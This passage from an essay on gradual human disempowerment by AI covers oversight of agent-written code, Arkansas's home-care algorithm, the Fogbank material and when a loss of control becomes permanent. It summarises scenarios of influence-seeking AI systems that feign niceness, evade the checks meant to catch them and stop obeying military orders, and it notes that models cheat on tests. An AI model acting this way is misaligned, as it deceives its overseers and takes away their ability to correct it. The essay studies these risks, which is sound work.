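This doesn't by itself show that the engineers have lost control of the work. Much of the output is intermediate work that nobody needs to see, and programmers have trusted compilers for decades without reading the machine code. But a compiler translates a program that somebody wrote in a precise language, and the rules of that language determine what the translated program must do. An engineer who asks an agent in English for a faster login page leaves many details open. The agent fills them in, and an engineer who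 doesn't read the result may never learn how.

Some evidence suggests that the code is no worse. According to the Korean summary, code written by agents was deleted or reversed at about the same rate as code written by people, when matched for the engineer, the month and the part of the codebase. The matching makes this better than most comparisons of its type, but the company was studying its own product and did not release the raw data.

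Counting reversals is also a way of judging code by its results, and it misses bad changes that nobody notices. If engineers look less closely at what agents write, the same rate of reversals could hide more faults. The rate also doesn't measure whether anyone could explain the code. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, developers understood their code less well when an AI assistant had helped them.

Even so, Anthropic's employees have kept a good deal of control so far. Agents spend around 80 percent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to respond, so they do stop and ask. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, also reports that the median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Hochstein notes the researchers' guess that this is because engineers now spend more of their time on strategy.

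Every manager can also see the time agents spend waiting, and can reduce it by answering faster or letting the agents ask less. Some employees have already built agents that sort other agents' requests or review their work. They have good reason to. People who can't read everything need to know where to look, and one engineer complained that agents with trivial requests sound exactly as urgent as agents with serious problems. At Anthropic, people increasingly learn where to look from another agent. In Critch's imagined scenario, boards canceled their meetings for the same reason, through a series of time savings that were each reasonable.

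How well people keep up with the agents' work may also depend on how often the agents fail. If a laboratory's agents failed at half of their research tasks, researchers would have to stay familiar enough with the work to notice failures and take over. If the agents succeeded 95 percent of the time, checking would usually feel like a waste of time, and fewer people would be able to do it when the agents did fail.

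### How Arkansas decided hours of care

Arkansas pays for aides who help disabled people at home with things like bathing, eating and getting out of bed. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgment to decide how many hours of help to give. The state then replaced that judgment with an algorithm. A nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, and the algorithm used about 60 factors from it to sort the person into a category with a fixed number of hours.

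Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours of home care a week. The program cut this to 32, although her condition had not improved. When she and others asked why, the nurses could say only that the computer had decided. Colin Lecher, who reported the case for The Verge in 2018, described state officials who could not explain the decisions either.

People found the errors because a legal aid lawyer, Kevin De Liban, took the state to court and got to see how the program worked. The contractor had installed a version that left out problems with diabetes. The contractor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. In 2018 a state judge ordered the department to stop using the algorithm, and the state later moved to a different assessment.

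This algorithm was a list of rules, not a neural network, and anyone who had the list could work out a person's hours with a pencil. The academics who had designed the system understood it, but the officials who ran it did not. The officials had the formal authority to change the program or switch it off throughout, but they didn't use it because they saw no sign that anything was wrong. In this case lost comprehension looks like a cause of lost control, since a court could correct the program once somebody had explained it. If the state had used a system that nobody could explain, De Liban might have proved that the hours had changed but not that they were wrong.

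The judge ruled against the department because it had not given the public proper notice of the new rule. He did not have to decide how many hours of help Dobbs needed, and it's not clear how he could have, since two careful nurses might disagree about it. The program always gave two people with the same answers the same hours, which was one reason for adopting it, but it also repeated its error about cerebral palsy consistently.

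### When a check can stand in for understanding

Some simple arithmetic shows what a check does. Let p be the share of a system's outputs that are bad, and m the chance that the check misses a bad one. If the check accepts every good output, then the share of accepted outputs that are bad is

p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

| Chance of missing a bad output | Bad share of what gets through, if half of all outputs are bad | The same, if 99 percent are bad |
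|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 percent | 9 percent | 91 percent |
| 100 percent (no check) | 50 percent | 99 percent |

In the top row, the producer's quality makes no difference. An AI could fail at a hundred thousand proofs for every one it gets right, and people could still rely on whatever the kernel accepts. This is why mathematicians lost so little by going a few days without an explanation. In the middle row, which is closer to software testing, a check that catches nine faults in ten works well for a good producer but is nearly useless for a bad one, so people need to know something about how the system works, or at least how often it fails. Reward hacking makes this harder because it raises m.

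The Arkansas case doesn't fit in the table because estimating p or m requires picking out the bad decisions, and officials had no agreed way to tell a wrong number of hours from a right one. When success is that hard to define, people can judge the results only by understanding the case in front of them, so this is where the loss of understanding matters most. Most government work is like this, and so is a good deal of research, including choosing what to study.

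Better tools can move some work up the table. Engineers can already write down exactly what a program must do and have a proof checker confirm that it does so, as Breitner did for con-leche, and AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. People then need to understand only the specification, which may be a page long, but somebody still has to be able to write it. Even if Arkansas had had a machine-checked proof that its program gave every applicant exactly the hours in the formula, a nurse would still have had to visit Tammy Dobbs to find out whether her hours were enough.

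## When lost understanding can no longer be regained

Arkansas could replace its algorithm because it still had nurses who knew how to visit people and judge what help they needed. If software had taken over the visits too, and nursing schools had stopped teaching that kind of judgment, a court could still have stopped the algorithm, but the state would have had nothing to put in its place. Writers on AI risk disagree about when a loss like this becomes permanent, partly because they are considering different obstacles to recovery.

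### Where writers put the point of no return

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes a period when people can no longer follow what the automated economy is doing but still understand it well enough to shut it down. They could scrap the new factories, or leave them idle while experts worked out what they were for. No country does so, because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant. Christiano compares this to riding a train that is already moving too fast to jump off and is still speeding up.

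These passengers haven't passed the point of no return by Critch and Krueger's standard, since they could still stop the machines if everybody agreed to. By the looser standard, they have passed it if no realistic action would restore control, which depends on whether the United States and China could realistically agree on a treaty.

Christiano doesn't name a later moment when recovery becomes impossible. Looking back, the experts in the story find no sudden event they could have avoided had they known. Part I of *What failure looks like* similarly suggests there may be no discrete point at which everyone recognizes that things have gone wrong. A threshold could still exist without anyone recognizing it, or there might be none. Suppose people's chance of regaining control, if they tried, started at 100 percent and fell each year by a tenth of its current value. It would be 35 percent after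 ten years, 12 percent after twenty and half a percent after fifty, and any year picked as the point of no return would be arbitrary.

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible" but don't say when it becomes so. They list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as a research question, and they believe that people can still intervene.

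Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, describes a tipping point at which it no longer makes sense to rely on human decisions, because AI makes better ones. Krook assumes that the AI acts in people's best interests, so people do better by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. That gives them a good reason to delegate, but it doesn't mean they are unable to stop. Krook first calls the decline of human autonomy "irrevocable", but later says only that people may take a long time to regain their skills.

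*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different kind of threshold. On its "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The main example is an imagined 2040 in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and unemployment have all worn society down. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work. A sketch of the process shows society partly recovering several times while becoming more fragile overall. If that is right, society's recovery from one crisis is weak evidence that it would recover from the next.

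*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) holds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and have no realistic means of restoring it. Heavy dependence on AI isn't enough, and neither is a long interruption of control. Failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain what blocks every realistic means of recovery.

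They also separate permanent losses that involve a catastrophe from those that don't. In words, their formula is

chance of permanent loss = (chance of a catastrophe × chance of not recovering from it) + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, a 10 percent chance of not recovering if one happens, and a 4 percent chance of losing control permanently without one. The total chance of an irreversible outcome is then 5 percent, and only 1 percentage point of that involves a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's collapse would count as a catastrophe, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen without any disaster that would prompt people to act.

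### Systems that seek influence

Part II of *What failure looks like* gives the most definite threshold, which is the point where society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. Christiano thinks AI systems that seek influence could cause such a failure.

Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of these might amount to expanding the system's own influence, as a corrupt official or a company obsessed with growth does. Such a system would score well, because people would give it more responsibility if it performed well. Its score would then look the same as the score of a system that simply does what people want.

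Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They could be common, because far more goals would give a system reason to seek influence than would match what its developers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so they might learn to do roughly the right thing while still too unsophisticated for influence-seeking to earn a good score. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

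If influence-seeking behavior did emerge in AI systems, it could be very hard to remove. When people favor systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano calls efforts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems" and argues that they need an epistemic advantage, meaning that whoever runs them must be able to see through influence-seekers' attempts to seem nice. Once AI systems think better than people do, people have to automate this work too, and the AI systems doing it may be influence-seekers themselves.

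People could understand AI better every year and still lose their advantage if AI systems learned to predict their overseers even faster. But an overseer doesn't always have to be cleverer than the system it oversees. Tax inspectors catch people who know more about accounting than they do, because inspectors choose when to look and can get bank records that the taxpayer cannot alter. Similarly, a proof checker can reject an AI's invalid proofs even though it is much simpler than the AI. So Christiano probably goes too far in suggesting that influence-seekers can avoid detection once they outthink their overseers. His claim is more convincing if AI systems also keep the records and build the sensors.

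Early on, influence-seeking systems have good reason to behave well, because people would shut down any that didn't. Occasionally one fails openly, for instance when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. If people fix these small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to take stronger precautions. Meanwhile, they rely more and more on automation. Once people can no longer recover from a widespread failure, the systems lose their reason to behave well, so such a failure becomes more likely as well as permanent.

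Christiano expects the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, the first time society is too weak to recover. In his scenario, a few AI systems go wrong, the disruption pushes others into conditions they weren't trained for, and frightened people make things worse. This closely resembles Kasirzadeh's triggering event, except that the survivors are left with capable AI systems they cannot get rid of.

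It could also happen without visible destruction. Military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happens, then find that the orders they give in response fail too. They would only then discover that they had lost their real authority some time before, while keeping all their formal authority.

So far, the evidence that AI models exploit tests is much stronger than the evidence that they seek influence. The cheating METR measured is a way to get a good score, and a model can cheat for that purpose without having goals beyond the test.

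### Rebuilding time and survival time

A society that has lost control might be unable to regain it for four reasons. Rebuilding the lost knowledge might take too long, rivals might gain from the attempt, someone powerful might oppose it, or people might no longer want it. Better understanding would remove some of these obstacles but not others.

Let R be the time people need to rebuild the knowledge and skills to do without a system, and S the time they can last without it. If the system stops, they cannot recover if

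R > S

The old argument that switching off the machines would be suicide is about an extreme case, in which people could survive without the machines for only a few weeks but would need many years to regain the understanding to replace them.

The United States faced a milder case with Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by submarines. American plants made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped. By 2000, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a program to refurbish the W76, it had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had left. The Government Accountability Office found in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, that the NNSA had recognized this as one of the program's highest risks.

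The NNSA planned to build a new plant early, practice in an existing pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. The new plant started about a year late, the NNSA didn't use the pilot plant as planned, and it developed a substitute only at a late stage. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule. By then it had spent $69 million on problems with Fogbank. By comparison, it spent about $2.1 billion on extending the lives of its warheads and bombs from 2003 to 2008.

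R was therefore at most about eight years, from 2000 to 2008, including all the other work on the warhead. S was longer, because the Navy still had its old warheads when the first refurbished one was ready, so the country had time to recover the lost knowledge.

Some critics thought officials had exaggerated the loss. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the audit showed terrible management, not a lack of expertise, and pointed to the auditors' finding that a better-run plan might have avoided the delay. But the NNSA did lack the expertise, and bad management then made R longer. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* notes that people had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads, when restarting production had only needed more emphasis. Both sides of that debate had a stake in how serious the loss looked.

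Engineers at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American warheads, later explained part of the difficulty. The old process had worked because of an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern cleaning methods removed. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s could judge whether the material was good but couldn't fully explain why, and they didn't know that the impurity mattered. Careful records shorten R, but even complete records of the old process might have left out the impurity's role because nobody knew about it. The engineers who recovered the process ended up understanding it better than the people they had learned it from.

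The same audit describes a way to lengthen S. The NNSA set its schedule for refurbishing another weapon, the B61 bomb, on the assumption that it could reuse a critical material. Later tests showed that it could not, and it then failed to produce a substitute. It met its schedule only because a change in the requirements let it use the original material after all, it could take some from retired bombs, and the government had cut the number of bombs it wanted. GAO found that the NNSA refurbished fewer than a third of the bombs it had planned to, at almost twice the cost per bomb. People who depended on a failing AI system might also manage for a while by using old stock and expecting less.

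Fogbank was also an easy case because the United States had working laboratories, plenty of money and a stock of finished warheads. If AI ran a country's food distribution and failed overnight, S might be a week. In the small model of learning and growth, people needed 16 years to go from understanding 5 percent of a system to understanding half of it, even after the system had stopped growing. If relearning food distribution took that long, R would be more than 800 times S.

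However, people don't have to switch a system off before they start learning to replace it. If it keeps working acceptably for a further time K while they learn, they are locked in only if

R > K + S

If a system is reliable and doesn't resist being replaced, K could be decades. The city with the AI patrol planner could train human planners for 16 years before cancelling its contract. Slow rebuilding is therefore dangerous mainly when combined with another problem, such as a sudden failure that cuts K to zero, growth that outpaces learning and makes R endless, or a system that resists replacement.

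Understanding can help people escape this lock-in when most of the recovery time would be spent learning. If they also have to build farms, power stations or the respirators that the characters in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" lacked, knowing how to make them helps only if there is time to build them.

### Rivals who would gain

The countries in Christiano's story refuse to stop because of their rivals, so understanding the machines better would not remove that reason.

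It might help them reach a treaty, though, because each country would have to be able to tell whether the other was cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability d. A country gains G from cheating undetected and loses L if the inspectors catch it. Cheating then pays if

(1 − d) × G > d × L

If G is 3 and L is 1, the treaty holds only if inspectors catch at least 75 percent of cheating. Late in Christiano's story, people can tell whether a factory makes consumer goods or weapons only by asking another AI system. A treaty that was possible in the early years could become impossible for this reason, even though ignorance never caused the rivalry.

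How much inspectors need to understand depends on the treaty. If it lets countries keep their safe systems and bans the dangerous ones, inspectors have to tell the two apart. If it requires everyone to shut down their largest data centers, inspectors can learn a good deal from satellite photographs and electricity use. The cruder treaty might remain enforceable long after the more careful one no longer was, but it would require every country to give up much more.

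Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to work poorly unless most countries adopt them, and regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. Even a stopgap would help where understanding is slow to rebuild, because slower growth gives people more time to learn.

### Opposition from systems and their beneficiaries

Opposition to regaining control may come from people as well as machines. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc made up of AI entrepreneurs, their employees, and workers at service and infrastructure firms whose livelihoods depend on AI's continued expansion. They would have money, political influence and a common interest. Explaining the dangers of AI to them might not weaken their opposition, because they could believe the explanation and still need their jobs.

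Jedlička also draws on research into lock-in, which finds that people often stay with a technology because of sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others, even when a better one is available. American railroads, for example, once used more than twenty incompatible gauges (distances between the rails), and Jedlička attributes the shift to a single standard largely to the Union's victory in the Civil War. So people can overcome sunk costs, though in that case it took an unusually powerful push. The railroads' owners also stood to gain from a common gauge, whereas the owners of an AI-run economy might only lose by giving back control.

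When AI systems themselves oppose a change, the value of comprehension depends on timing. Early on, it could be decisive, because people who can tell which systems are seeking influence can remove them while humans still have the power to do so. Once those systems run the police and the army, identifying them no longer helps much, as in Christiano's scenario, where the generals know exactly which machines have stopped obeying.

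### People who no longer want control back

Krook's scenario doesn't require opposition, because everyone is comfortable. The main comparison is with conservatorship, in which an American court gives someone else the power to make a person's decisions. The singer Britney Spears was placed under one in 2008, and her father controlled her money and work while she continued to tour. In June 2021 she told the court, "I just want my life back", and the conservatorship ended that year.

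Spears's conservatorship is a poor example of permanent loss because she wanted her freedom, had fans campaigning for it, and could appeal to a judge who had the power to grant it. If AI held all of humanity in conservatorship, nobody would be outside it to campaign for its end. It would be even harder to escape if people no longer wanted to.

Krook also discusses the claim by slaveholders in the American South that enslaved people were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, replied that "slaves sing most when they are most unhappy". His reply shows how badly observers can misjudge people who have no power to complain. But the people Douglass described were not content, so his reply doesn't settle what to think about people who really are. For those people, Krook relies on the assumption that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy. Tom Davidson would probably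 reject that assumption, since he thinks that refusing to delegate to a well-aligned AI might be a grave mistake.

Contented people may also not have lost control at all. Control is an ability, so people still have it if they could take their decisions back but prefer not to. They could lose it if their ability decayed from disuse, so that R had become very long by the time their grandchildren changed their minds. They could also lose it if the systems shaped what they want. In Christiano's story, most people are happy, but partly because society has avoided every path on which its forecasts showed them unhappy, so their contentment is no longer good evidence that things are going well.

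If people would want control back once they knew what they had given up, telling them might be enough. But if they would stay content even with full knowledge, more information would change nothing, and outsiders might have no good reason to interfere.

People may also stop wanting control because they have tried to regain it and failed. Chin and colleagues count being unable to change one's goals as a way of losing control, and one of their examples is giving up after the first goal fails. A public that has seen several badly directed reforms fail might also give up.

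Most of the scenarios involve more than one of these locks:

| | Slow rebuilding | Rivals | Opposition | Contentment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Late in the story | From early on | At the end, from machines | For most people, until the end |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Not discussed | Yes | Yes, from systems that pursue simple goals | Partly, since people are getting richer |
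| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Yes | Not essential | Yes, from influence-seeking systems | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Partly, as people stop training | Yes | Yes, from companies and states | Possible, if AI shapes culture |
| Krook | Yes | No | Yes, from institutions that prefer AI | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh | Yes, after a collapse | Not essential | Not essential | No |

Measures against one barrier to regaining understanding may do nothing about another. Food reserves and people trained to work without AI would help a great deal after the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but would do little in Krook's scenario, where a contented population would see no reason to use them.

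### Can people respond as the problem emerges?

A common reply to these scenarios is that a slow process leaves time to respond. Christiano partly agrees, since people in a slower version of his 2021 story would have more time to solve the problems. The story also leaves out almost all of the huge amount of alignment work that people and their AI assistants would be doing in those years. He thinks this work would be reasonably likely to fail, but doesn't assume that it must.

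The usual explanation for why lost understanding could become impossible to regain is that people would need the abilities they are losing in order to respond. They have to notice that something is wrong, work out what to change, and have enough influence to change it, so extra time helps less if they become worse at using it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment may undermine the ways societies normally correct their course, and may cause kinds of harm that people can't recognize in advance.

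Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose people will lose control for good in year 30 unless they have finished responding by then, and that a response begun today would take five years. If it always took five years, they could safely wait until year 25. Now suppose that every year of waiting makes the response take 10 percent longer, because there are fewer experts and more to undo. A response begun in year t then finishes in year

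t + 5 × 1.1ᵗ

To finish by year 30, they have to start before year 13. Anyone who assumed the response would always take five years would think in year 13 that they could wait another 12 years.

Waiting could also make the response faster. If better AI sped it up by 10 percent with each year of waiting, people could start in the last few months before the deadline and still finish in time. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI improves people's ability to respond more than reliance on it weakens that ability over the same period. The recent evidence from mathematics is encouraging, since researchers needed only days to find simpler proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. But they started from a correct result, and nobody was trying to stop them.

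Sienicki and Sienicki compare the time between important changes in AI with the time institutions need to assess and respond to each one. If the changes come faster than institutions can respond, institutions fall behind, though they may still be safe if existing safeguards cover the new behavior or if they can delay deployment until they catch up. Even a process that lasts decades can move too fast for them. If a new system arrives every six months and a proper review takes two years, three more systems will arrive before the first review ends.

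The NNSA's experience gives some support to both sides. It noticed the problem with Fogbank about seven years before it needed the first warhead, and it had a sensible plan. It carried out every part of the plan late or badly, but still succeeded because it had allowed enough time for mistakes. It could allow that time because it knew from the beginning that it had forgotten something, whereas a society losing its ability to judge results might not know that it had.

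People could partly avoid this problem by deciding on a response while they still understand the system. The city could have its officers plan the patrols by hand for one week every year and compare the results with the AI's. Langdon Winner proposed something similar when he suggested disconnecting technologies to learn how much people need them. The exercise would show roughly how well the city could cope without the system, and the practice would keep R short. The council could also write into the contract that if the officers do much worse than the year before, the vendor may not take on more police work until the officers' results recover. Enforcing that rule would take very little understanding of the AI, but the council would have to sign the contract while the vendor still needed the city's business.
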